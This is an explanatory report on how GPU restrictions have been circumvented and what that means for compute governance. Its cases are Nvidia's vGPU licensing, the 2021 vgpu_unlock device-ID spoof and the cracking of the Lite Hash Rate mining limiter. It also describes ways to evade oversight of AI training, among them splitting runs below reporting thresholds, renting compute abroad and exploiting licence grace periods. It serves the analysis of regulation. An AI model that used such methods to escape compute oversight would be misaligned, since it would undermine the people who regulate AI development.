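# How restrictions on GPU use are circumvented, and what this means for compute governance

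## What restrictions on GPU use are and where they are enforced

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images on a screen, but around 2010 to 2012 researchers began to train neural networks on them. Larger, more expensive versions now fill the data centres where companies train and run AI models. Restrictions on GPU use determine who may have these chips, how many, and for what purpose. Chip makers impose some of these restrictions, above all Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's estimate. Governments impose others, such as the limits the United States has placed on exports of the fastest AI chips to China since October 2022. Some laws also impose obligations that depend on the amount of computation used to train a model.

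Compute governance means regulating AI through the computing hardware, or compute, that trains and runs it. Circumvention, broadly, is any way of escaping a restriction's effect, whether or not it breaks a law. How well compute governance can work depends a good deal on how hard circumvention is. Some of the practical experience with circumvention comes from restrictions that chip makers set for commercial reasons.

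### Why regulators chose computing power

Two papers laid out most of the argument. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for checking what large numbers of AI chips had computed. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the general case for regulating compute. Both papers credit Hwang's work from 2018, and both came after the American export limits of October 2022.

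Sastry and colleagues begin by noting that making an AI system takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so once somebody has published a dataset or a training method, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and no government can recall the copies. Chips are physical objects, and the case for governing compute rests on four properties that data and algorithms mostly lack.

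Compute is detectable because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips working together. By the paper's estimate, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips consumes more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is excludable because anyone who wants to use a chip must have it or rent it from someone who does, and the holder can always cut off access. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and measure how many operations per second each one performs. It also comes from few suppliers. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, and Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design was above 90% when Sastry and colleagues wrote. They estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips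 produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule could cover them without affecting phones and laptops.

Later data support the claim about counting, within limits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how the research institute estimates five chip designers' sales, by model, from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' work and press coverage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, and its *Hyperscalers control most compute* attributes 71% of the stock at the end of 2025 to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. A regulator who could demand sales records could presumably make better estimates than Epoch AI, which works from public documents. But sales records show only the first buyer, and chips are sometimes resold.

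A government that knows where the chips are still may not know what they are being used for. Shavit points out that training a model for crime takes the same hardware as training a useful one, and that at most the code and the data differ. Shavit proposed that software on each chip save, at random moments, a fingerprint of the part of the neural network in that chip's memory. The chip's owner would keep a record of every training run, so that an inspector could test whether the declared run produced the fingerprint. Governments would keep a register of who owns each chip, starting when it leaves the factory. This seemed practicable because, in 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips of the necessary grade.

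Inspectors would need to examine only a small share of the chips, since a large training run leaves traces on many of them at once. Suppose that a fraction q of an owner's chips carries a trace of a forbidden run. A random sample of s chips then misses every trace with a probability of about (1 − q)^s, and to catch the run with probability p the inspector needs

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

If one chip in a hundred carries a trace, an inspector has to check about 230 chips for a 90% chance of finding one, whether the owner has ten thousand chips or a million. Shavit applied a fuller version of the formula to the whole world, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of training compute). To have a 90% chance of finding such a run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine roughly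 232,000 chips a year. At a thousand chips each, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Shavit's assumed stock of chips is still about 50% larger than the one Epoch AI estimated in May 2026.

Shavit's plan has three weak points. Nobody had a secure method for matching fingerprints to training records, and Shavit left that as an open research problem. Shavit also accepted that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, so inspectors would have to check the hardware for tampering. Finally, hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by 2023, and many lacked the necessary security features.

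Some critics reject the premise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed and existing mechanisms, presents Mueller's position as the strongest sceptical one. Mueller argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure. The dispute depends on whether advanced training will continue to need large, tightly connected clusters. If developers can spread a training run over many small sites, they no longer need a large, visible installation, and the run becomes much harder to detect. Sastry and colleagues conceded this possibility in 2024. They also warned that monitoring compute threatens privacy, and that the power to deny access to it could serve incumbent firms or oppressive governments.

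### The layers, from the silicon to the border

A restriction can act at any of eight layers. They differ most in who has control once the chip has left the seller.

The innermost layer is the silicon. The designer decides which circuits a chip contains and which of them work, and can give each chip a permanent serial number or a secret key. After the sale, the designer cannot change any of this, and the owner can do so only by physically attacking the chip. This is difficult on the newest chips because their features are, according to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), smaller than most common circuit-editing tools can resolve.

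Firmware is low-level software that runs on the GPU. The maker keeps control over which firmware can run after the sale, because a chip can reject any that lacks the maker's cryptographic signature. The owner still decides whether and when to install an update. Shavit worried that an owner could keep running an older signed version, or put off the update until just before an inspection, unless the chip blocks old versions and reports which one it runs. Shavit cites Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining as a precedent for restrictions in firmware.

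The driver is the software through which an operating system controls a GPU. Nvidia writes its own drivers, but they run on the owner's computer, under an operating system the owner administers, so the owner can keep an old version or try to alter the new one. Adding a restriction to a driver costs the vendor little because it needs no new hardware, but it gives the vendor little control over a determined owner.

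Some software also needs a temporary licence from a server, and it stops or slows down if the licence isn't renewed. Nvidia sells its vGPU software under licences. This software divides one physical GPU among several virtual machines, which are computers imitated in software. The vendor controls the supply of licences, but the customer controls the machine that runs the licensed software, including the code that checks the licence. Sastry and colleagues describe a similar scheme for the chip itself, in which a regulator would periodically renew an on-chip licence and the chip's performance would drop if the licence expired.

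A contract that forbids a use of a GPU does not prevent it, because the owner keeps full technical control. The vendor has to discover the breach before it can sue or refuse to supply the owner again.

At the cluster layer, a fast network joins individual chips into a machine that can train a large model. The data centre's operator controls the cluster through this network. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that could exchange data at full speed only within an authorised group, which would permit small installations and hamper large ones. Ansari classifies such on-chip limits as speculative and reports that they are becoming less useful because new training methods need far less communication between chips.

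Unlike hardware sellers, cloud providers keep the chips and rent out time on them, so they can end a customer's access. For billing, they already log the types of chip and the hours that each customer uses, and Ansari rates both this monitoring and the suspension of accounts as deployable today. Their customers include some of the most important users, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which get almost all of their compute from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. But if one provider turns a customer away, the customer can try another provider or another country, and Sastry and colleagues note that providers have a profit motive to grant too much access.

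The outermost layer is the border, where a state decides which chips may leave and for whom. Until November 2026, American rules required a licence to export advanced GPUs to about 40 countries, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries, wherever those companies operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Once a chip has crossed the border, the exporting state has no technical control over it and can only investigate, impose penalties and threaten to cut off future supplies. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, extended that legal control on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under this rule,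 a foreign data centre may need American authorisation for chips it has already installed if it starts to provide large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China. BIS still cannot switch those chips off, and it depends on exporters and data centres to check who the customers are.

### Commercial restrictions and state restrictions

Vendors restrict GPUs largely to protect their prices. They sell similar silicon at different prices by disabling features in the cheaper product, a practice called market segmentation. It can withstand a fair amount of circumvention, because the vendor loses at most one sale when an enthusiast unlocks a feature at home. A government that restricts GPUs only to slow a rival down can also tolerate some circumvention, but one that wants to prevent a single dangerous training run can tolerate hardly any.

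The likely opponents also differ. A hobbyist has a few cards at most and no laboratory, and risks little, but can publish a bypass that thousands of others then use. A company has engineers, money and perhaps thousands of chips, but also assets that a court can seize. A state can run its own semiconductor laboratories, shelter smugglers and ignore foreign courts. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* focuses mainly on the threat of a clandestine project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock chips, and treats a state that attacks them openly as the harder case. Ansari thinks it implausible that even a state would open and edit thousands of chips one at a time, and considers a backdoor planted during design or manufacture a more serious danger.

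A customer who breaks a vendor's terms risks a lawsuit or the loss of support, whereas regulators can impose civil and criminal penalties. A firm with property and staff in the regulator's country has to take the regulator's penalties seriously, but a foreign government does not.

Evidence from commercial restrictions therefore applies only partly to state restrictions. If hobbyists have defeated a check, a company or a state could too, so a government would be unwise to rely on it alone. But the failure of a vendor's lock does not show that a state's rule would fail, because the state can add inspections and prison sentences. The success of a vendor's lock proves even less, since perhaps nobody with a laboratory had a reason to attack it. For example, Nvidia built the H100's security features to keep cloud customers apart from one another, and a RAND report that Ansari cites found that they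 do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack. Vendors also have more reason to enforce restrictions that protect their own price structure than to enforce a state's export rule, which loses them sales.

### Four forms of circumvention

The most direct way to circumvent a restriction is to remove it, so that the chip does what its maker or a regulator had prevented. Users did this when they unlocked Nvidia's virtualisation features on consumer cards. Removing a restriction often breaches the software licence, and whether it also breaks a law depends on the country and the method. If a state had ordered the lock, removing it would very probably be an offence.

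A firm can instead stay just below the restriction. When the United States limited the performance of chips for export to China, designers could make a chip that fell slightly short of the limits. This is lawful until the government changes the limits to cover the chip. Staying below a threshold can also involve concealment. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could in theory have been passed off as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Splitting a job to avoid a reporting duty resembles splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks, and it would be unlawful under any rule that counts the pieces together.

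Circumventing a restriction means getting the same computing power by another route. For years, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could legally rent them in a third country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from BIS that the service of providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules. The November 2026 rule now requires a licence for chips that serve such a customer above a certain scale. Smuggling chips through a third country also circumvents the restriction, but it was always illegal.

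The remaining form leaves the restriction in place but reduces the need for the restricted resource. Examples are training algorithms that reach the same result with fewer operations and methods that make slower, unrestricted chips good enough. Such research is almost always lawful, and most of it would happen without any restriction because compute is expensive. Sastry and colleagues expected it to weaken compute governance unevenly. The compute needed for any given level of capability falls each year, but the compute needed for the most capable new models had been rising, and they expected it to keep rising as long as larger training runs were worthwhile. On that view, a rule for very large clusters still applies to the newest models but stops covering each older level of capability as reproducing it takes less compute.

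## vGPU licensing and the unlocking of virtualisation on consumer cards

Nvidia charges extra to let customers share a graphics card among several virtual machines. Its sharing software, vGPU, runs only on certain professional and data-centre cards and requires paid licences. Nvidia therefore has to enforce two restrictions, one on the model of card and one on the number of licences. Hobbyists defeated the check on the card's model in 2021, but Nvidia's own manuals show that it relies partly on the contract to enforce the number of licences.

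### How several machines share one GPU

Several virtual machines, or guests, can run on one physical computer, the host. A program called the hypervisor divides the host's processors and memory among the guests. For example, companies use virtual machines to give staff remote desktops. One powerful graphics card can often serve several people at once, since few need all of it for long.

The simplest way to give a guest a GPU is pass-through. The hypervisor assigns the whole card to one guest, whose driver controls it much as it would on an ordinary computer. No other guest can use the card in the meantime, which *MaLV-OS* (2025), a proposal for an operating system for machine learning in the cloud, describes as the main limitation of pass-through.

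vGPU divides the card's memory and its time. Nvidia's management software runs on the host alongside the hypervisor, and an Nvidia driver runs in each guest. Each vGPU has a fixed portion of the card's memory, so a card with 24 gigabytes could hold four vGPUs of 6 gigabytes each. The guests take turns on the processing cores, and each has the use of all of them for a fraction of a second. Depending on the scheduling policy, a guest gets either a fixed share of the turns or a larger share when the others are idle. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey of GPU security, notes that vGPU also keeps the guests' address spaces separate, which stops one guest's programs from simply reading another's data. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service, which runs several programs on one GPU at the same time, lacks this isolation, and the survey considers it unsuitable where different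 customers share a machine.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a feature of some newer cards, divides the circuits themselves. Each instance has its own cores and its own share of the memory, and all the instances run at the same time, so a heavy workload on one has much less effect on the others. Nvidia can combine MIG with vGPU by giving each virtual machine an instance. Nvidia's engineers did this on an RTX PRO 4500 card, where one virtual machine ran a particle simulation while another provided a Windows desktop.

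Single-root input/output virtualisation (SR-IOV) lets one card appear to the rest of the computer as several devices. The card presents a physical function, through which the host manages it, and several virtual functions, each of which the hypervisor can assign to a guest as though it were a separate device. *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (2024) gives Nvidia's GRID, an earlier name for its vGPU products, and AMD's MxGPU as examples. SR-IOV does not determine how the guests divide the cores and memory, which they still do by taking turns or through MIG.

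### How Nvidia enforces the licence

According to version 14 of Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a guest starts with its GPU at full capability and requests a licence over the network from a licence server, which holds the licences the customer has bought. If one is free, the server lends it to the guest, which keeps it until shutdown and then returns it.

A virtual machine that gets no licence runs at full capability for 20 minutes. The vGPU software then caps the frame rate at 15 frames per second and slows any program that uses CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computation on GPUs. Most AI software for Nvidia cards depends on CUDA. After 24 hours the cap falls to 3 frames per second and CUDA stops working. The software also limits the resources available to a vGPU, so some applications run incorrectly or fail to start. Both stages remain in Nvidia's guide to release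 20, though Nvidia has since issued release 21.

Version 8 was much stricter. According to Nvidia, an unlicensed vGPU was capped at 3 frames per second and had no CUDA from startup until it obtained a licence. By default, a guest that already had a licence could go up to a day without contacting the server.

AI work is now licensed under a different product, AI Enterprise, Nvidia's paid suite of software for running AI on its GPUs. According to Nvidia's *Licensing* page for the suite, an unlicensed guest again has 20 minutes at full capability, after which its computing performance drops directly to an idle level. A licensed guest that loses contact with the licence server keeps full capability for seven days by default, and customers who run their own server can change this period.

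Nvidia is now more lenient than it was in version 8 towards a guest that has just started or whose connection fails. A strict check also hurts paying customers, since a broken licence server can leave a whole office with unusable desktops. Nvidia gives a similar reason in its description of its licence system, which also claims that AI Enterprise software runs with or without a connection to the server. That claim contradicts the rules on idling. The passage is probably left over from an earlier scheme, since it still refers to licences per CPU and Nvidia now sells them per GPU, so the detailed rules for vGPUs are the better guide.

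Nvidia offers a licence server that it hosts itself and one that customers can install in their own data centres. Customers who install their own administer the computers that run both the licence server and the guest's driver.

Nvidia does not technically check for a licence for some uses. The end-user agreement requires a licence to run ordinary office applications on a passed-through card, or on a computer without a hypervisor, but the machine never borrows one from the licence server. Nvidia's standard status command still reports the product as licensed, so an auditor cannot tell from its output whether the customer has paid.

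### The server with eight GPUs

The version 14 guide also lets us work out how many licences Nvidia left to the contract to enforce. Suppose a company passes all eight GPUs in a compute server through to one virtual machine. It needs eight licences, one for each GPU. The software enforces only one licence per virtual machine, so only the contract obliges the company to buy the other seven.

The contract requires one licence per GPU, but the software enforces only one per virtual machine. A company that distributes n GPUs among m virtual machines, with at least one in each, therefore needs n licences, of which the software enforces m and the other n − m are required only by the contract. If each GPU had its own virtual machine, the software would enforce all n.

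Version 14 had a similar gap for shared applications. Each concurrent user needed a licence, but the software enforced only one, so with 50 concurrent users, only the contract required the other 49 licences.

The eight-GPU example no longer holds in this form. In version 16, Nvidia dropped compute vGPUs from its vGPU software and supported them through AI Enterprise instead. Its vGPU licensing guide for that version has no compute-server licence and no rule about passing GPUs through to such a server. Nvidia's licensing terms for AI Enterprise require a licence for every GPU in a server that hosts any AI Enterprise software. But customers need to install the licence system only if they use the compute vGPU drivers, which a server with passed-through cards does not. Rafay, which sells software for managing GPU infrastructure, also lists pass-through among the deployments without licence enforcement.

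A company that ran AI Enterprise on the same server today would therefore need eight licences, but apparently no software would check for them. According to Rafay, a company that ran only basic CUDA programs would not need a licence.

For shared cards, by contrast, Nvidia seems to have tightened software enforcement. In version 14, a guest with several compute vGPUs needed a licence for each, but the software enforced only one. Under the current rules, the software is to enforce one licence for each vGPU assigned to a guest, and there is no longer any mention of further licences required only by contract.

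Nvidia has also made some of the counting unnecessary by selling the licence with the card. Each H100 PCIe and H200 NVL card comes with a five-year AI Enterprise subscription. A company with eight of these cards has already paid for eight licences, so until the subscriptions run out, it gains nothing by hiding any of the cards.

Where Nvidia relies on the contract, it needs information from its customers. Its vGPU terms (Nvidia, 2024) require customers who offer the software as a service to report how much of it their users are using when Nvidia asks by email, up to once a month. These customers must also report any misuse they know of or suspect. They would save money by undercounting use, though a false report could lead to a lawsuit.

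### The bypass of 2021

On 12 April 2021, Notebookcheck's *Hack allows unlocking GPU virtualization functionality on consumer NVIDIA cards* reported that a group of enthusiasts had published vgpu_unlock, a modification that made Nvidia's vGPU software work on some consumer cards. It worked only if the consumer card had the same chip as a data-centre card that supported vGPU. The GeForce GTX 1080 Ti gaming card has the same GP102 chip as the Tesla P40 data-centre card, and the GeForce RTX 2080 has the same TU104 chip as the Tesla T4. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack* explained that the silicon in the cheaper cards could support the feature and only software blocked it. It estimated that some users could save thousands of dollars on a professional card.

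Lilly's *How To Unlock NVIDIA Virtualization On GeForce GPUs* explains, based on the vgpu_unlock project's own notes, that the driver decided whether a card supported vGPU by reading its PCI device ID, a number that identifies the model of device installed. This number contains no secret, and it reaches the driver through software that the computer's owner controls, so vgpu_unlock could replace it with the number of a supported card. The vGPU software could then use the consumer card normally, because it had been written for the same chip.

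The bypass used a false model number to defeat the restriction on which cards could run vGPU, but the guest virtual machines still checked separately for a licence.

The bypass also had limited practical use. It required a Linux host with KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and did not work on hosts running VMware's software, which many companies use. Tom's Hardware concluded that it was useless for most users. Notebookcheck noted that an unlocked card could not fully replace Nvidia's professional products, which the makers of professional applications had tested. Companies pay for that testing and for support as well as for the feature. This suggests that Nvidia lost little business, although none of these reports gives figures for how many people used the bypass or what it cost Nvidia.

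### What changed with the Ampere generation

All three reports listed the same five chips. GP102 and GP104 belong to the Pascal generation, which Nvidia sold to consumers mainly as the GeForce 10 series. TU102 and TU104 are Turing chips, found in the RTX 20 series. GA102 is an Ampere chip, found in the RTX 30 series, and its place on the list is doubtful.

In *SR-IOV on NVIDIA 40x0 or 50x0?*, a 2025 discussion on a Linux forum, one participant recalled reports that vgpu_unlock worked only up to the RTX 20 series. The participant added, also from memory, that Nvidia had physically disabled the function on later chips with fuses, tiny links that a manufacturer can permanently break. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence for either claim.

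Other documents make the first of these claims plausible. Virtuozzo's *Preparing nodes for GPU virtualization*, a manual for a commercial virtualisation platform, explains that the host creates a vGPU on top of the card's single physical function on older Nvidia cards, and on top of an SR-IOV virtual function on Ampere and newer cards. Nvidia's professional Ampere cards have such virtual functions, but TechPowerUp quoted a 2021 answer in which Nvidia said that its GeForce cards did not support SR-IOV. If so, a false model number should no longer be enough, because even if the driver accepted a GeForce card as a professional one, it would still need virtual functions that the card does not present.

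Nobody in these discussions established whether Nvidia removes SR-IOV from consumer cards with fuses or with firmware. A user on Nvidia's developer forum asked, in *vGPU for consumer hardware*, whether GeForce hardware was incapable of SR-IOV. "Simon", apparently a member of Nvidia's staff, replied that vGPU was a licensed product with its own software and expected that it would never come to consumer cards, but did not answer the question about hardware. The user then asked about the RTX 3090, which shares its architecture with the professional RTX A6000. Whether Nvidia uses fuses or firmware affects how strong the restriction is, because a blown fuse is permanent, whereas a firmware restriction is only as strong as the chip's protection against altered firmware.

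None of the three reports on vgpu_unlock included a reaction from Nvidia. Nvidia had allowed pass-through on GeForce cards shortly before news of the bypass appeared, as a beta feature of its R465 driver. This let one virtual machine use the whole card, which met some hobbyists' needs without giving them vGPU. The move to SR-IOV most likely ended the bypass on new cards, but it was not a response either, since the Ampere cards that used it were already on sale. It did not affect the Pascal and Turing cards that people already owned.

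### From a price lock to compute rules

A sceptic of compute governance could cite vgpu_unlock as a precedent. Nvidia designed both the chip and the driver, but still could not stop a few hobbyists from using a feature it had reserved for more expensive cards. A government that relies on Nvidia to build restrictions into its chips might expect the same result.

The bypass removed a price distinction but did not add computing power. A GTX 1080 Ti performs the same number of operations per second with vGPU as without it, and four busy virtual machines sharing the card each get about a quarter of its time. A law limiting the speed of chips or the computation used in training would therefore have been as effective after April 2021 as before.

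vGPU matters little to the largest AI developers in any case. A training run that occupies thousands of GPUs has no use for a quarter of one. For smaller jobs, as *MaLV-OS* notes, developers mostly use containers, which keep programs apart under a single operating system and need no virtual machine. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, which it introduced in the same year, is a closer parallel in this respect because it restricted the speed of the calculation itself.

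The sceptic is right about the kind of check that failed. Nvidia's driver ran on the owner's machine, accepted the card's device ID without proof, and controlled a chip that was physically able to do what Nvidia had forbidden. A regulator's check with the same design would have the same weakness. If inspectors accepted a list of GPUs that a data centre's own management software had compiled from device IDs, an operator could disguise expensive cards as cheap ones, the reverse of what vgpu_unlock did. Inspectors would need to examine the cards or ask for a proof that the host's software could not forge.

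The bypass also took almost no effort to copy, and Nvidia could not withdraw the code once the enthusiasts had published it. An attack that requires someone to open each chip does not spread this way.

Some data-centre GPUs can already provide stronger proof of identity. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes how Nvidia's confidential computing features, which protect customers' data while a GPU processes it, give the chip an identity fused into the hardware and produce signed measurements of its firmware and configuration. A remote verifier can check the signature against Nvidia's keys. If the owner alters the signed data between the card and the verifier, the signature becomes invalid. To impersonate another chip, the owner would have to extract a secret key from the hardware or find a flaw in the design.

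The failure of a device ID is therefore no evidence that a check of this kind would fail, but hardware checks may still be vulnerable. Someone who found a flaw in the firmware that produces the signed measurements could publish a way to exploit it, just as the enthusiasts published vgpu_unlock, and it might work on every chip of that model. Proof of identity also restricts nothing unless someone acts on it, and the paper notes that Nvidia's mechanism does not establish where the machine is. The mechanism is also unavailable on consumer cards, though this matters less for compute governance, which is mainly concerned with data-centre models.

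The apparent failure of vgpu_unlock on Ampere cards is at best weak evidence for hardware restrictions, because probably only hobbyists had much reason to try to get around them. It does fit the view that a function missing from the card is harder to restore than one that a driver refuses to use.

Nvidia's licence rules are relevant to regulation in a different way, because proposals for on-chip licences, such as the one that Sastry and colleagues describe, also depend on regular renewal. Any such scheme needs a rule for chips that lose contact with the licensing authority. Suppose that a regulator copied the seven days that AI Enterprise allows, and that the owner of 20,000 H100s cut the connection. If each chip achieved 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly 40% of its peak, the cluster would perform

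20,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 604,800 ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

before the restriction took effect. That is about half of the training run of 10^25 FLOP that Shavit wanted inspectors to be able to detect. A vendor loses at most a week's licence fees, whereas a regulator who wanted to prevent a particular training run could find that half of it was complete. A shorter period would reduce this risk, but then a fault at the licensing authority could quickly stop lawful work on every chip that depended on it.

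On the eight-GPU server, Nvidia's software could have verified every licence perfectly and still missed seven of the eight GPUs, because it counted virtual machines and the contract applied per GPU. Better cryptography would not have solved this. Rules on training compute can have the same mismatch. They are written in terms of operations, whereas cloud providers' billing records measure hours of chip use. If a developer spreads one run over several accounts or providers, each set of records can be accurate without any of them showing the run's total, which is what the rules depend on.

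## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, 2021–2022

In February 2021 Nvidia began selling a graphics card that detected mining for the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slowed it down. It soon put the same limit, called Lite Hash Rate (LHR), on most of its new gaming cards. The vGPU checks reserve a feature for certain cards and customers, whereas this limit let owners use the whole card for anything except mining. Many people had a financial reason to defeat the limit until Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, so it was in effect a large public trial of a rule against one use of a chip.

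### What the limiter did

Ethereum relied on mining to keep its record of payments secure. Miners competed to find a number for which a hash function gave a small enough result. Nobody can practically run such a function in reverse, so miners had to guess, and a miner's expected income was proportional to the number of guesses per second, called the hash rate. Ethereum's hash function constantly read from a large table in memory, which suited graphics cards because their memory is fast. When mining became more profitable in late 2020, miners bought up cards that gamers wanted.

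Nvidia announced the limit a week before it released the GeForce RTX 3060. Writing for the company, Wuebbling (2021) explained in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the card's driver would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. In practice, an RTX 3060 computed about 25 million hashes a second instead of a little over 45 million.

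The same announcement introduced the CMP, a line of cards only for miners. The cards had no display outputs, so miners could not later sell them to gamers. They also used electricity inefficiently. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, the fastest CMP model would do 86 million hashes a second on 320 watts, while a GeForce RTX 3080 did 98 million on 224 watts. Nvidia presented the limit as a help to gamers, but the company also stood to gain from ordinary market segmentation if miners moved to a separate product with its own price.

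### Protecting the code and recognising the calculation

Owners can alter a driver, so a limit in the driver alone would have been weak. Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo wrote that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia*, 2021). Nvidia gave few details, but Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported that the scheme relied on checking the signatures on the driver and the firmware, which only the holder of Nvidia's private key can produce. Nvidia had also encrypted the firmware of its gaming cards since the Turing generation, which made the firmware very hard for owners to read and modify.

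Recognising mining is a matter of judgement, unlike checking a signature, which has a definite answer. The limiter has to infer what a program is doing from its behaviour, and the card's owner can rewrite the program at will. If Nvidia makes the test narrow, miners can change their programs until they no longer meet it, but a broad test slows down other people's work. Perfect protection of the detection code would prevent neither error. Tom's Hardware suggested in February 2021 that a clever programmer might fool the card, or that miners might turn to other currencies.

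It is still unclear how broad Nvidia's test was. PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs* describes a limit on Ethereum alone. *Latest NVIDIA Drivers Remove LHR Limiter From GPUs* adds Etchash, a close relative of Ethereum's algorithm, and Autolykos, which the currency Ergo uses. Guru3D's *In the latest driver, NVIDIA removes the hashrate limiter* extends the effect to all memory-intensive mining. Nvidia may have widened the test between versions. If the limiter detected mining mainly by heavy memory use, it would have had trouble distinguishing between currencies whose mining is memory-intensive.

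### From the first rumour to the end of the limit

The first headlines about a bypass were mistaken. On 10 March 2021 an anonymous Twitter account posted a screenshot of RTX 3060 cards running at 45 million hashes a second, and stories such as TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* followed. Two days later, The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* (2021) explained that the cards had been mining Conflux, a currency the limit didn't cover, and still reached only 25 million hashes a second on Ethereum. Kristy-Leigh Minehan, a mining expert, told The Block that a real bypass would need Nvidia's private key, which in effect meant help from an insider.

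Within days no insider was needed, because Nvidia accidentally released a test driver containing code meant for internal use that removed the limit in some configurations. The driver went to developers and some Windows users, and the card accepted it because its signature was genuine. Smith pointed out that it also had no expiry date and that too many people had copies for Nvidia to recall it. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter has been cracked* gives results of 46 and 47 million hashes a second, which is practically full speed.

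Those results came from a single card, installed as it would be in a gaming computer. Miners usually attach many cards to one machine through narrower connections, and the driver still checked the width of the connection. That check was designed to detect a mining rig by its hardware, whatever calculation the card was running, which is probably why it still worked after the main limit was gone. The driver was also for Windows, whereas industrial miners preferred Linux.

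Nvidia could not fix the cards it had already sold, so it changed the new ones. From mid-May 2021 it shipped a revised RTX 3060 that needed a newer driver, according to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief*. Later that month it extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* confirmed that cards already bought would keep their full speed.

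The limit held the new cards to about half speed until August. On 15 August, TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported that a mining program called NBMiner had raised the rate from 50% to between 68% and 70% of the original. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner* (2021) relayed one user's test, in which an RTX 3060 Ti went from 30 million hashes a second to 40.5 million, about two-thirds of the 60 million that AnandTech listed for the card without a limit. Another program, T-Rex, used the idle 30% of a card's capacity to mine a second currency alongside Ethereum.

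On 23 February 2022 Nvidia discovered that intruders had breached its network and taken employees' credentials and proprietary information, according to its statement in IT Pro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands* (2022). A group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and said it had a terabyte of data, including source code for the limiter. It threatened to publish files about Nvidia's hardware unless the company removed the limit from every 30-series card, a demand quoted in Computing's *Hackers warn Nvidia to open-source their GPU drivers or face data leak*. Days later it also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers permanently open source.

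Lapsus$ also offered a bypass for sale. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* reports that the group had used the stolen code to build a driver without the limit and first asked $10 for it, then $1 million, but does not mention anyone testing the driver. The claim needed testing because another supposed unlocker had turned out to contain malware a week earlier (Sims, *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm*). Lapsus$ apparently never published its bypass.

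On 7 May 2022, NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, released a full bypass. In tests for Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, the speed of an RTX 3080 Ti rose from 77 million hashes a second to between 108 and 110 million. NiceHash estimated that more aggressive settings could raise it to about 120 million. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* cites another test of the same model at 117 million, though a few owners of the RTX 3060 saw no improvement. The bypass did not at first work on two models that Nvidia had launched in January 2022, the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which had a third version of the limiter. On 19 May, TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported that NiceHash had recovered 90% of their speed.

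On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to proof of stake, a system without mining in which owners of the currency secure the payment record by putting up their holdings as a deposit. Nvidia's drivers stopped applying the limit the following month. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) noted that the company did not mention the change in its release notes. A user noticed it when an RTX 3080 Ti reached 112 million hashes a second.

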